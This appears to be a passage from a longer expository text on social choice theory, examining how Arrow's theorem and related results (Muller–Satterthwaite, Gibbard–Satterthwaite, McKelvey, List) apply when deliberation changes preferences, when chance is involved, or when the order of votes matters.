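One proposal is that a change in preferences is acceptable if it brings people closer to what they really wanted all along. Pyne defends a version of this, which he calls Discovery. He argues that people have preferences they are unaware of and can even be wrong about what they prefer. His example is a shopper who intends to buy a particular basket of goods but has forgotten what is on the list. The list in the shopper's pocket determines what those goods are, not anything in the shopper's head. Pyne thinks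 people's preferences may similarly emerge only in their dealings with others. If he is right, some apparent changes of mind leave people's real starting preferences unchanged, and a result can respect those preferences while overriding the rankings people announced.

Arrow considered a similar idea in his book. He described an "idealist doctrine" on which each person has one ranking that guides everyday behaviour and another, in some sense truer, that would apply under ideal conditions. On this view, democracy is justified because free discussion is the best way to find the moral aims that people implicitly share. According to Mackie, Arrow worried mainly that the doctrine conflicts with liberalism. The doctrine is dangerous because those who run the indoctrination camps could also claim to be revealing what people truly want, and the graduates would agree with them.

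Another approach is to look at how the discussion went. Jürgen Habermas held that in an ideal discussion only the force of the better argument moves anyone. Joshua Cohen, in a 1989 essay on deliberation and legitimacy, asked that participants be free, give reasons for their proposals, and take part as equals, whatever their wealth or power outside the discussion. The villagers could meet these conditions, but the camps could not, because nobody there is free to disagree. The hospital director's colleagues also fail because they ask for no reasons, as do the 99 voters, who came to like A without anyone having argued for it.

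Conditions like these are difficult to apply. Mackie complains that some theorists count a discussion as deliberation only if it has all the desirable features, which makes deliberation good by definition but doesn't show anyone how to organise it. Formal rules may also not be enough to keep out other influences. *Deliberative Democracy, Preference Change, and Social Choice* (2003), a Duke University doctoral dissertation, argues that whether deliberation changes people's preferences depends on its rules, the ideas available in the culture and people's emotional responses, as well as how they think.

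Actual debates also tend to meet the conditions only partly. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* discusses the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each side suspected the other's reasons were a cover for partisan politics, and the invasion cut the debate short. Yet the government kept trying to justify its decision, and its opponents kept replying with reasoned criticism. Someone has to judge whether a debate like this came close enough to the ideal for the opinions it produced to count.

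A more practical test is whether people keep supporting the decision. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* argues that decisions last longer and serve a group better when they rest on interests people understand well and the parties can keep supporting them. Good discussion may then clarify a conflict without resolving it, leaving the group to negotiate or vote. Lasting support is not enough, since the effects of indoctrination can last a lifetime. Better evidence would be that people kept their new opinions after learning how they had acquired them. The villagers could learn everything about the laboratory report and still want to avoid A, but the councillors would change their minds again if they found out that the engineer had invented the corrosion.

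John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn base a theory of legitimacy on Arrow's theorem in their 2014 book, *Social Choice and Legitimacy*. They argue that governing always involves trade-offs between conflicting goals, and that a legitimate government must explain the ones it makes. They claim that at least one possible choice can always be explained this way, though not every choice can. This suggests that a group that overrides its members' starting preferences owes them an explanation, and an especially good one if they were unanimous. But we still need to know whether the explanation is true, and whether it is what changed people's minds.

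We cannot tell from rankings alone whether a change in preferences is objectionable. Imagine a second village with the same three sites, where the water at A is clean. A landowner who wants the well at B has forged a laboratory report that looks exactly like the genuine one in the first village. The forged report affects any initial rankings just as the genuine one would, so the two villages have the same transformation function, the same voting rule and the same composed procedure. Arrow's conditions refer only to people's rankings and the social ranking, so both villages meet the same conditions. To object to the forgery, the villagers would have to consider why they changed their minds, and a profile contains only their rankings.

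## What if the result depends on more than people's starting rankings?

The five villagers who began by ranking the well sites ABC switched to BCA during their meeting because of the laboratory report on the water at A. Without the report, they would have kept ABC. The same starting rankings can therefore lead to different results, so List's functionality assumption fails.

Arrow's theorem also requires that the result be a ranking, that every profile have one, and that the options and people stay the same. A procedure that fails any of these requirements is not a social welfare function, but a closely related theorem often still applies.

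### Reasons and evidence

Suppose the villagers are certain to see the report, whatever rankings they bring to the meeting. Each villager moves A to the bottom and keeps B and C in the same order. They then vote by majority. Their starting rankings now determine the result. A comes last, and whichever of B and C most people prefer comes first.

The villagers could have arrived with any rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies. The procedure never produces a cycle, and nobody is a dictator, since anyone who starts out preferring A to B is overruled. Independence holds because the order of B and C depends only on how people rank those two, and A's position never changes. Weak Pareto fails, for example when everyone starts with ABC.

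If there is no report, nobody changes their mind and the meeting is an ordinary majority vote. The vote respects every unanimous preference, but it can end in a cycle, so this time social ordering fails.

The same reasoning covers any procedure that depends on more than people's starting rankings. If we hold everything else fixed, including the evidence and how persuasive each person is, we get a rule that turns starting rankings into a result. Arrow's theorem applies to any such rule that lets people start with any rankings and always produces a group ranking. Fixing the other factors differently can give a rule that breaks a different condition, as in the village, but no such rule can meet all five.

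This argument assumes that people's rankings can vary while everything else stays fixed, which may be impossible. In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's reason-based account of preference, people's rankings follow from which features of the options matter to them and how much weight they give each one. If we fix how much each villager cares about clean water and a short walk, and what they believe about the sites, we also fix their rankings. Each slice then contains only one profile, so unrestricted domain fails within it.

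Arrow's theorem still applies to the procedure as a whole, provided that for every profile, some set of reasons would lead people to hold it. For each profile, we can choose one such set and record the ranking the group would reach. These choices define a rule that assigns a social ranking to every profile, so the rule must violate weak Pareto, independence or non-dictatorship.

But the reason-based account makes it easier to accept a violation of independence. If rankings follow from reasons, the engineer on the bridge council must have had different reasons for ranking the options CBA than for ranking them BAC, so we have no grounds to expect the council to rank A and B in the same order both times.

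A group could also vote on the reasons themselves. List warns that giving a procedure richer information of this kind does not automatically avoid the impossibility results. He models opinions as judgments on connected propositions, and one of his examples is a panel of three climate experts:

| | Emissions are above a threshold | If they are, temperatures will rise by 1.5°C | Temperatures will rise by 1.5°C |
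|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List sets out a theorem about rules for combining such judgments. Suppose a rule works for every combination of consistent judgments, always gives a consistent and complete answer, and preserves complete agreement. If it also decides each proposition separately and in the same way, it must be a dictatorship. Rankings are a special case, in which every proposition has the form "x is preferable to y".

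The panel could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. It would then predict a temperature rise that two of its three members don't expect. This procedure always gives consistent answers, but the panel's answer about temperatures no longer depends only on what the experts think about temperatures, so the counterpart of independence fails.

### Chance

The result of a discussion might also depend on luck, such as who happens to remember a good argument. The simplest random procedure is to put everyone's ranking in a hat, draw one and adopt it. The same starting rankings can then lead to different results.

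If we restate Arrow's conditions in terms of probabilities, this procedure meets all of them. It always produces a ranking. The chance that x finishes above y is the proportion of people who prefer x to y, so x is certain to finish above y if everyone prefers it. How people rank other options doesn't affect that chance. With at least two people, nobody is sure to get their way if everyone else disagrees.

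But suppose 99 people have the ranking ABC and one has CBA. There is a 1% chance that the group adopts CBA, the exact reverse of what the other 99 people prefer. If somebody had drawn the ranking the day before and kept it secret, we would call the procedure a dictatorship by the person whose ranking was drawn, even though nobody yet knew who that was.

Suppose we list in advance how every coin toss and draw in a random procedure will turn out, including any lot that decides the order of the steps. For each possible list, the starting rankings determine the result. If the procedure meets the other four conditions for every possible list, then by Arrow's theorem there is a dictator for each one, and chance only decides who it is.

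A group could instead require only that the conditions hold for the overall probabilities. With three options, it could toss a coin between two rankings that agree on exactly the pairs that everyone agrees on. If three people have the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB, they all prefer A to B but disagree about the other pairs, so they could toss a coin between ABC and CAB. If there is no pair they all agree on, they could toss a coin between ABC and CBA.

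Under this rule, x is certain to finish above y if everyone prefers x to y, and has an even chance if people disagree. The probability depends only on how people rank those two options. The rule also isn't equivalent to choosing a dictator by lottery. In a group of three, anyone who disagrees with the other two about a pair gets their way half the time. A lottery would therefore have to choose each person with a probability of 50%, which is impossible because the three probabilities would add up to 150%.

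The rule avoids both dictatorship and a lottery over dictators, but it makes the number of people on each side almost irrelevant. A single person who disagrees with 99 others still gets their way half the time. Salvador Barberà and Hugo Sonnenschein analysed random social rankings in 1978. In 1986, Prasanta Pattanaik and Bezalel Peleg added a condition on how the chances may change when some options are removed, and again got something close to a lottery over dictators.

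Research on strategic voting leads to a similar conclusion. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that use people's rankings to give each option a probability of being chosen. He called a rule strategy-proof if nobody could do better, on average, by misstating their ranking. Choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter is strategy-proof. So is drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them, because a false ranking could only help the option the voter likes less.

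Gibbard considered both rules unattractive, but he proved that if people's rankings contain no ties, every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of similar rules. In each of these, either only one person's ranking affects the result or only two fixed options can win.

Drawing two options can exclude the one that everyone prefers. If everyone ranks A first, B second and C third, and the draw produces B and C, the group chooses B. With three or more options, a strategy-proof rule that never chooses an option when everyone prefers another must be a lottery over dictators.

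Even such a lottery can be worse for everyone than a compromise. Suppose one person has the ranking ABC and another has CBA, and each gives their favourite ten points, B nine and their least favourite none. Drawing a name gives each of them five points on average, whereas choosing B would give both nine. Gibbard showed that if a strategy-proof rule never leaves everyone worse off than another lottery would, it must make one person a dictator.

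### Choosing a single option

When a committee chooses one option instead of ranking them all, Arrow's theorem does not apply directly. But if starting rankings determine the choice, the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem does.

Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite published this theorem in 1977. It uses a condition called monotonicity in place of independence. Suppose a rule chooses x, and then some people's rankings change, but no option moves from below x to above x in anyone's ranking. A monotonic rule must still choose x. The theorem covers monotonic rules that give a result for every profile without ties, where there are at least three options and each can win. Under any such rule, there is one person whose favourite always wins.

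The bridge council shows how a discussion can violate monotonicity. When the engineer starts with CBA, the council chooses A. When she starts with BAC, it chooses B, although A has risen from last to second in her ranking and her colleagues' starting rankings are the same. A loses because her colleagues learn about the steel from her low opinion of C. The council was right to change its choice, just as it was right to violate independence.

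So a committee that gives up on a full ranking still has to choose between a dictator and a rule that can drop an option when its support rises. In some profile, such a rule also gives someone a reason to misstate their ranking, as the dishonest engineer did to stop A.

According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule uses rankings to choose one option without any element of chance, then someone can sometimes gain by misstating their ranking, the rule has a dictator, or no more than two options can ever win. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a more general theorem about game forms. He defined a game form as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". Each person chooses an action, and the actions together determine the outcome. These actions could be speeches, threats or offers as well as votes, so a whole committee meeting could be a game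 form.

A strategy is dominant for someone if no other strategy would serve that person better, whatever the others do, so there is no need to guess the others' plans. Gibbard proved that if a game form without chance guarantees everyone a dominant strategy whatever they prefer, it either has a dictator or allows at most two outcomes. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the analysis to game forms that involve chance.

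This result is very broad, but it assumes that people's preferences stay the same while they play, so it doesn't cover discussions that change them. Suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings ABC, BAC and BAC, and will decide by majority. If person 2 stays at home and votes by post, B wins. If she comes to the meeting, person 1 will persuade her to adopt ABC, and A will win. Staying at home is better for her according to her current ranking, but coming is better according to the ranking she would have afterwards.

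We can't say which strategy is best for her until we decide which ranking to use. The same difficulty affects the idea of manipulation. In *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the 1973 theorem, Vlek points out that manipulation only means something if we know people's honest preferences. Person 2 would be honest if she announced BAC before the meeting or ABC after it.

The theorem still matters when a procedure changes some people's minds, because a procedure open to everyone has to deal with people whom nobody can persuade. If such people could arrive with any preferences, no nontrivial procedure can guarantee all of them a dominant strategy.

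### Procedures that never reach a result

Some discussions never settle, like the one at the circular table, where everyone keeps adopting the ranking of the neighbour on the right. With three people and three options, that discussion settles only if everyone starts with the same ranking, so it produces a result for just 6 of the 216 profiles without ties.

A smaller gap might not avoid Arrow's theorem at all, if people can still rank some three of the options in any way.

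In practice, a group that fails to decide usually still ends up with one of the options. Suppose a committee keeps its current arrangement, A, unless all its members name the same favourite before midnight. Every starting profile now has a result, and each option can win. No member is a dictator, because none can change the arrangement alone. By the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, this procedure must violate monotonicity.

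It does so when all but one of the members have B as their favourite and the other member has the ranking CBA. If she names C, the committee keeps A, her least favourite. If her ranking changes to BCA, the committee chooses B, although A has not moved in anyone's ranking. So although the deadline gives the committee an answer for every profile, a member whose true ranking is CBA can get B instead of A by pretending that B is her favourite.

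### New options and new people

People often think of new options while they talk. Suppose three people are choosing between A and B, and persons 1 and 3 prefer A. Person 2 then suggests C, and their rankings become ABC, BCA and CAB. A had a majority before the suggestion, but now the majority preferences form a cycle, and two of the three people prefer C to A. Their original rankings could not have determined this result, because those rankings did not include C.

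A new option can also solve the problem. If the same three people think of D and all like it best, their rankings become DABC, DBCA and DCAB. Majority rule still produces a cycle among A, B and C, so it doesn't rank all four options, but the group can choose D. A good mediator may help a group more by finding an option like D than by persuading anyone to change their mind about A, B and C.

Arrow's framework doesn't allow for this kind of invention, because it starts with a fixed set of options. We could include every option that anyone might suggest, but we would have to assume that people already rank them all, and it is hard to see what it means to rank something one has never imagined. Their starting preferences would partly be our guesses about what they would have thought.

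The theorem applies more naturally once the suggestions have stopped, when the options are fixed and the voting rule combines people's rankings of them as usual. If people could end up with any combination of rankings, the theorem still applies, even though the group invented some of the options itself. The group can escape the theorem only if inventing options rules out some of those combinations, for instance by reliably producing an option that everyone likes best.

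New people raise a similar difficulty. If three residents of the neighbouring hamlet join the five villagers at their meeting, the procedure has to combine eight rankings instead of five. The result then depends on who attends and what they want, not only on the villagers' rankings. But we can treat each possible list of attendees as a slice, and Arrow's theorem applies within each slice as before if the people on that list could hold any rankings.

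The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that real voting rules have to work for many sets of candidates and voters, but argues that Arrow's theorem is still relevant to them. If no good method exists for even one election with a fixed set of candidates and voters, presumably none exists that people could use in every election.

### When only one profile matters

Arrow's conditions apply to results for many possible profiles, but a meeting takes place only once, and people bring one set of rankings to it. If the villagers all start with ABC, it may seem irrelevant what they would have decided if they had started with other rankings.

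Ian Little's 1952 objection to Arrow supports this thought. He objected that when tastes change, the new social ranking need not resemble the old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people took his objection to favour the approach of the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who looked for a social ranking suited to the one profile that people actually have. Samuelson argued in 1967 that Arrow's varying profiles were irrelevant to this task, as Feldman and Serrano recount in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2008).

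Independence compares two profiles that agree about a pair of options, so it rules nothing out when there is only one profile. Arrow's proof no longer works either, because it moves from one profile to another.

But from 1976 onwards, several economists proved impossibility theorems for a single profile. Robert Parks, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng were among the first. These theorems replace independence with neutrality, which applies within one profile. If people are divided over w and z exactly as they are over x and y, the social ranking must treat the two pairs the same way. The theorems also assume that the profile contains enough disagreement.

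Feldman and Serrano have a very short proof for two people. We can follow it with the profile that completed Arrow's own proof, in which person 1 ranks the options ABC and person 2 ranks them CAB. Both prefer A to B, so A must go above B. Person 1 puts C below both A and B, and person 2 puts it above both. Since they divide the same way over A and C as over B and C, neutrality requires the social ranking to put C above both, below both, or tied with both. C cannot tie with both, because A is above B. If C is below both, the social ranking is ABC, the same as person 1's, so person 1 is a dictator. If C is above both, it is CAB, the same as person 2's, so person 2 is a dictator.

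With three people, this much disagreement may not be enough. Feldman and Serrano give an example with the rankings ABCD, CABD and ACDB. Majority rule ranks the options ACBD, and nobody is a dictator. If the third person swaps A and B, giving BCDA, majority rule produces a cycle among A, B and C.

Their theorem for larger groups therefore needs a stronger assumption about disagreement. For any group of two or more people that always prevails when its members agree, there must be three options x, y and z such that some members rank them xyz, the other members rank them zxy, and everyone outside the group ranks them yzx. This is the pattern of a majority cycle. The theorem also strengthens neutrality: if x is ranked above y, then w must be ranked above z whenever w has at least as much support against z as x has against y.

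This is much less disagreement than earlier theorems required. In 1979, Robert Pollak assumed that every possible pattern of rankings over three options occurs somewhere in the profile, which for three people means 36 patterns. Parks's version needed at least 27 options for three people. Feldman and Serrano need only three options, because the original majority cycle contains enough disagreement.

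Samuelson attacked neutrality with an example about sharing 100 chocolates between two hungry people. If person 1 has all of them, many of us would say that giving one to person 2 is an improvement. Each wants as many chocolates as possible, so the two disagree about this change. Neutrality then requires that person 2 get their way whenever the two disagree about how to divide the chocolates, so it is best to give person 2 all 100.

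Feldman and Serrano reply that we could instead call the first two divisions equally good, and neutrality would then make every division equally good. They add that neutrality holds for majority voting and for any other rule that only counts who prefers what. But Samuelson's main point still holds: anyone who wants to share the chocolates fairly has to look at how many each person has, and rankings do not contain that information.

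Discussions give further reasons to reject neutrality. Suppose A, B and C are restaurants, and the two people with the rankings ABC and CAB talk before choosing. Person 1 has heard that C has doubled its prices, so person 2 moves C below A. Person 2 has heard that the cook at B has left, so person 1 moves B below C. Both now rank them ACB. Person 1 started with both A and B above C, and person 2 started with C above both, yet person 1 prevailed on A and C while person 2 prevailed on B and C. This breaks neutrality, but neither has reason to complain, since each gave way where the other knew more.

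Hylland observed that dictatorship also means less when there is only one profile, and Feldman and Serrano accept that some dictators are innocuous. They reply that a dictatorship could be much less acceptable in other worlds, each with its own single profile. But considering those worlds means considering how a procedure would treat other profiles, which Samuelson had called irrelevant.

Amartya Sen, and later Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin, argued that the dispute was not really about the number of profiles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anyone who agrees with Little can keep a rule that covers every profile and drop the conditions that connect results across profiles, such as independence. A group that tolerates violations of independence for starting preferences has in effect accepted most of what Little wanted.

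Other profiles still matter for judging a procedure after a single use. The economist Serge Kolm suggested in 1996 that preferences people might have had are relevant to justifying the procedure. A villager who suspects that the chair fixed the result beforehand wants to know whether the result would have been different if people had arrived with other rankings, and nobody can tell that from their actual rankings alone.

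## What if the result depends on the order of the steps?

Committees often compare options in sequence. They vote on two of them, put the winner against the next, and continue until only one remains. The order of these votes can affect the result even if nobody changes their mind. In the original cycle, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each order of voting then leads to a different choice:

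| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |

The option that enters last wins each time, so the same rankings can lead to any of three results. Whether this puts successive voting outside Arrow's framework depends on how the committee decides the order.

### Fixed orders, chairs and lots

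Suppose the committee must always vote on A against B first. The order is then part of the procedure, so the starting rankings determine the choice, and the procedure is a social choice function. By the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either have a dictator or violate monotonicity. The cycle is a case where it violates monotonicity. C wins at first, but if person 1 switches from ABC to BAC, B beats A and then beats C. C now loses, although person 1 ranked it last both times and nobody else's ranking has changed.

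A fixed order can also produce a full ranking. The committee chooses a winner, removes it, and then votes on the remaining two options. This gives CAB in the cycle and BCA after person 1's switch. Everyone still ranks B and C as they did before, but C is now below B instead of above it, so the procedure violates independence. Arrow's theorem covers this procedure like any other rule that gives a ranking for every profile.

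If a chair picks the order, the result depends on the chair's decision as well as on the rankings. In the cycle, a chair who knows how everyone will vote can make any of the three options win. An option that beats both of the others wins in every order, so with three people and three options, the chair's decision matters only in the 12 profiles that produce a cycle.

Suppose person 1 is the chair and always uses this power to help their own favourite. The starting rankings then determine the result again. The committee chooses the option that beats both others if there is one, and person 1's favourite if there isn't. The committee that talked only to avoid a cycle made the same choices, but there person 1's favourite won because person 1 persuaded person 2. So a procedure that changes minds can make the same choice as one that doesn't, whatever rankings people start with.

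If the committee draws lots for the first pair, each option in the cycle has a one in three chance of winning. This is a random procedure, and each possible draw gives a fixed order.

### Choosing an option that everyone likes less than another

With three options, a committee with an odd number of members and no ties cannot end up with an option that every member ranks below another. Suppose every member prefers w to z. For z to win, the third option, y, would first have to beat w. But then most members would prefer y to w, and therefore y to z, so z could not beat y.

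With four options, this protection disappears. Take these rankings:

- Person 1: w, z, x, y
- Person 2: x, y, w, z
- Person 3: y, w, z, x

The committee starts with w against y, and y wins because persons 2 and 3 prefer it. Then x beats y with the votes of persons 1 and 2, and z beats x with the votes of persons 1 and 3. The committee chooses z, although all three people prefer w to z. They never vote on that pair because w lost in the first round.

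A different fixed order would not solve the problem, because any other order fails in the same way on a profile made by swapping the names of the options. Choosing the order by lot would only make the bad result less likely. Two of the 24 orders in which the four options could enter lead to z, so z would still have a one in twelve chance of winning.

The committee could add a final check and replace the winner if everyone prefers one of the rejected options. This would restore weak Pareto, but the result would still depend on the order. In the original cycle, for example, there is no unanimous preference, so the check would not change the winner.

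### Path independence

Arrow defended social ordering in the 1963 edition of his book, after Buchanan's criticism, by arguing that it keeps a choice from depending on the path taken to it. This defence relies on the social preference being transitive, meaning that if a group prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Arrow did not develop the idea of path independence, but Plott (1973) defined it exactly.

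Plott's definition concerns a method he called divide and conquer. A group splits the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses again from the options it kept. The procedure is path independent if every way of splitting the options leads to the same final choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the three-person cycle. If the group first chooses from A and B and from B and C, it keeps A and B, and then chooses A. If it first chooses from A and C and from B and C, it keeps C and B, and then chooses B.

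A social ranking prevents the result from depending on the order of the steps. The top-ranked option wins in every set that contains it, so it survives to the end however the group divides the options. A procedure whose result depends on the order therefore lacks the property that Arrow later thought was the purpose of a social ranking.

The group has to use the same ranking throughout. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) uses "fixity" for the requirement that a single social preference settle the choice, whichever options are available. The Borda count can violate this requirement. In the earlier group of five, where three people ranked the options ABC and two ranked them BCA, the count gave BAC, so B won. If the group first applies the count to A and B alone, A wins by three points to two and then beats C by the same margin, so the group chooses A instead.

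The group could avoid this by counting points once and using the resulting ranking, BAC, for every later choice. The order of the steps would then make no difference, but the list of options still would. A chair who wanted A could leave C off the list, and A would win. In *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, Vannucci (2022) distinguishes control over the order, which a transitive social preference makes harmless, from control over the list, which can still affect the result. According to Vannucci, Arrow's main argument for independence was the need to prevent control over the list.

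### Keeping path independence with a weaker condition

Path independence doesn't require all of Arrow's social ordering condition. It is enough for strict social preference to be transitive, even if ties are not.

Suppose a group of two ranks one option above another only if both members prefer it, and otherwise declares a tie. If the members' rankings are ABC and CAB, the group puts A above B and ties C with both. This is not a ranking, because in a ranking two options that tie with C also tie with each other. But the group has no cycle of strict preferences. If it keeps every option that no other option beats, it ends up with A and C however it divides the options.

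The group must carry ties forward for this to work. Suppose instead that it breaks each tie immediately, using the list BCA. If it compares A and C first, C wins the tie-break and then loses the next one to B. The group chooses B, although both members prefer A to B. If it had compared B and C first, it would have chosen A.

Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can meet this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions, but he noted that few people would find his rule attractive. Allan Gibbard proved in the same year that every such rule has a serious drawback. A particular set of people, the oligarchs, gets its way whenever its members agree, and if they disagree about two options, those options tie. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with only one member. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, calls these rules liberum veto oligarchies, after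 the veto that every member of the old Polish parliament held.

For two people without ties in their own rankings, Arrow's 1950 proof shows why. If person 1 prevails over person 2 on one pair, then person 1 prevails on every pair and is a dictator. This part of the argument uses only strict social preferences, so it still works under the weaker condition. If neither person ever prevails, every disagreement produces a tie, and the two people form an oligarchy. Arrow ruled out this possibility by assuming that ties carry over from one pair to another, which the weaker condition doesn't require.

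In a larger group, the oligarchy may include everyone or only a few people. If it includes all 100 members of a society, any one of them can turn a preference shared by the other 99 into a tie. With an oligarchy of three, the other 97 have no say when those three agree. The rule treats people equally only if it gives everyone a veto, but then it leaves most options tied.

### How far can a chair steer majority votes?

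In the three-person cycle, the chair can choose any option because all three belong to the cycle. The chair may have much more power when there are many possible policies. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when options vary along several dimensions, such as budgets that divide money among many departments, a sequence of majority votes generally leads from the first to the second of almost any two options.

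McKelvey's assumptions about people's preferences are fairly weak. A small change in policy must never cause a sudden jump in how much someone likes the policy, and no two people may have the same preferences over any region of policies, however small. McKelvey also points out that the votes can lead to an option that everyone likes less than some other option.

For example, three people start with £100 each, and each cares only about their own share. The chair proposes four changes in turn, and the group can waste money as well as share it.

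| Proposal | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £100 | £100 | £100 | |
| First | £150 | £150 | £0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second | £0 | £200 | £100 | 2 and 3 |
| Third | £1 | £1 | £298 | 1 and 3 |
| Fourth | £2 | £2 | £2 | 1 and 2 |

Each proposal makes two people better off than the one before. After the third vote, person 3 has almost everything. After the fourth, the group has thrown away £294 and everyone has much less than at the start.

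The chair has this power only under certain conditions. *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* (Chung and Duggan, 2019) notes that McKelvey's conclusion fails for particular patterns of preferences in which some option would not lose a majority vote to any other. The chair must also know everyone's preferences and be free to choose the proposals. In the example, people also vote on each proposal as though it were the last. If persons 1 and 2 could see where the votes would end, they would have little reason to accept the first proposal.

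The chair can sometimes still control the result when people look ahead. In the three-person cycle, suppose the first vote is A against B. The winner then faces C, which would beat A but lose to B. People who look ahead therefore treat the first vote as a choice between C and B, and B wins because persons 1 and 2 prefer it. By the same reasoning, starting with A against C leads to A, and starting with B against C leads to C. The chair can still get any option, but needs a different order than if people didn't look ahead.

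When a policy has several dimensions, a chair can move the group towards the centre of people's views much more easily than away from it. Feld, Grofman and Miller show this in *Limits on Agenda Control* using the geometry of voters' preferences, and they conclude that plausible sequences of votes will probably end somewhere central. McKelvey's theorem establishes that extreme results are possible, but not that a real committee, with limited time and rules about proposals, is likely to reach one.

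### Deciding one proposition at a time

Order also matters when people reason their way to a decision. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) describes someone who has an initial inclination to accept or reject each of several propositions and considers them one at a time. They follow each inclination unless it conflicts with what they have already accepted, in which case the earlier decisions take priority.

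One of List's examples is a person who is inclined to accept all of these:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should be free to decide, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime among young people.
- If it reduces crime, it is justifiable.

If the first two propositions come up first, the person concludes that national service is unjustifiable and must later reject the claim that reducing crime would justify it. If the last two come up first, the person concludes that national service is justifiable and must later give up one of the claims about freedom. The person reaches opposite opinions in the two cases, even though every inference is valid and they learn the same information in both.

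List proves that two orders can lead to opposite answers on some proposition exactly when the person's initial inclinations contradict each other, as they do here. If the inclinations are consistent but the person has overlooked something that follows from them, one order may settle a proposition that another leaves open.

A group can have the same problem even if all its members are consistent. In an example that List adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three members of a government vote on whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. They all agree that they can afford two of the increases without raising taxes, but not all three.

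| | Education | Health care | Defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out an increase. It then approves more money for education and health care, and has to refuse the increase in defence spending that two members want. If it leaves taxes until last, it approves all three spending increases and has to raise taxes. None of the members wants the tax increase, but they disagree about which spending to give up to avoid it.

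Changing the voting rule may not stop the order from mattering. Like the theorem about the climate experts, List's result covers rules that accept any consistent views and decide each proposition separately and in the same way. If such a rule also treats all members alike and the group must reach a verdict on every proposition, some combinations of views will give the group contradictory inclinations, and the result will then depend on the order.

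Groups can escape by dropping one of these assumptions, but doing so has drawbacks. If the government acts only on unanimous views, it will refuse to raise taxes whatever the order of the steps, but it will never decide which spending to increase. Requiring a large enough majority can also prevent opposite answers. For a set of five propositions and their negations, as here, List's theorem requires more than four-fifths support, which for three members still means unanimity. The government could instead adopt one member's views on everything, which would be consistent but ignore the other two.

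Majority voting also works if we can line people up so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side of its opponents. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, so the group is as consistent as that person. The government doesn't fit this pattern, because each member opposes a different spending increase, and whoever stood in the middle would have supporters of that increase on both sides.

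A fixed order stops a chair from exploiting these effects, but members can still exploit them by misstating their views. Suppose the government always considers taxes first, then education, health care and defence. Member 3, who cares most about defence, can pretend to oppose the health care increase so that it fails and leaves room for more defence spending. When the three-person committee always votes on A against B first, person 1 can vote as though they ranked the options BAC and get B instead of C. List shows that if the order would make no difference and more support never counts against a proposition, nobody can gain by misstating their views.

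### Three kinds of discussion

The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson suspected in 1997 that the result of a political debate depends heavily on who speaks when and when the debate stops. Chung and Duggan test this idea with a formal model that has a limited number of positions and a fixed set of arguments. Each argument ranks all the positions without ties or cycles.

Their example is a choice between a luxury sedan, a minivan and a sports car. The arguments concern fuel economy, cost and performance, and they rank the cars in the pattern of the three-person cycle:

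| Argument | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | Sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Cost | Minivan | Sports car | Sedan |
| Performance | Sports car | Sedan | Minivan |

In what Chung and Duggan call myopic discussion, a new position replaces the current one whenever the argument under consideration favours it. The participants ignore what happened earlier, and every useful argument keeps coming up. Suppose they start with the sports car. When they consider fuel economy, they move to the minivan and then to the sedan. When they consider cost, they move to the sports car and then to the minivan. When they consider performance, they move to the sedan and then back to the sports car.

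Such a discussion can settle only on a position that no argument counts against, and here every position has an argument against it. The discussion may even keep returning to a position that is worse than some other according to every argument.

Constructive discussion adds the restriction that an argument that has justified one position can introduce another only if it ranks the new one higher. Each argument can therefore only move up its own ranking, so the discussion must end. It ends at a position that some argument ranks first.

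But the order of the arguments can determine which position that is. Suppose the participants start with the sedan. They move to the minivan because it is cheaper, to the sports car because it performs better, and back to the sedan because it uses less fuel. Each argument has now led them to its top choice, so nothing can move them again. They could have finished with the minivan or the sports car by starting with a different car and using the arguments in a different order. Chung and Duggan prove that any argument's top choice can be the result of some constructive discussion.

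Neither kind of discussion uses people's starting rankings. If we fix the starting position and the order of the arguments, a constructive discussion always reaches the same position, whatever the participants wanted before. Everyone may have originally preferred a different position, as when the villagers read the laboratory report.

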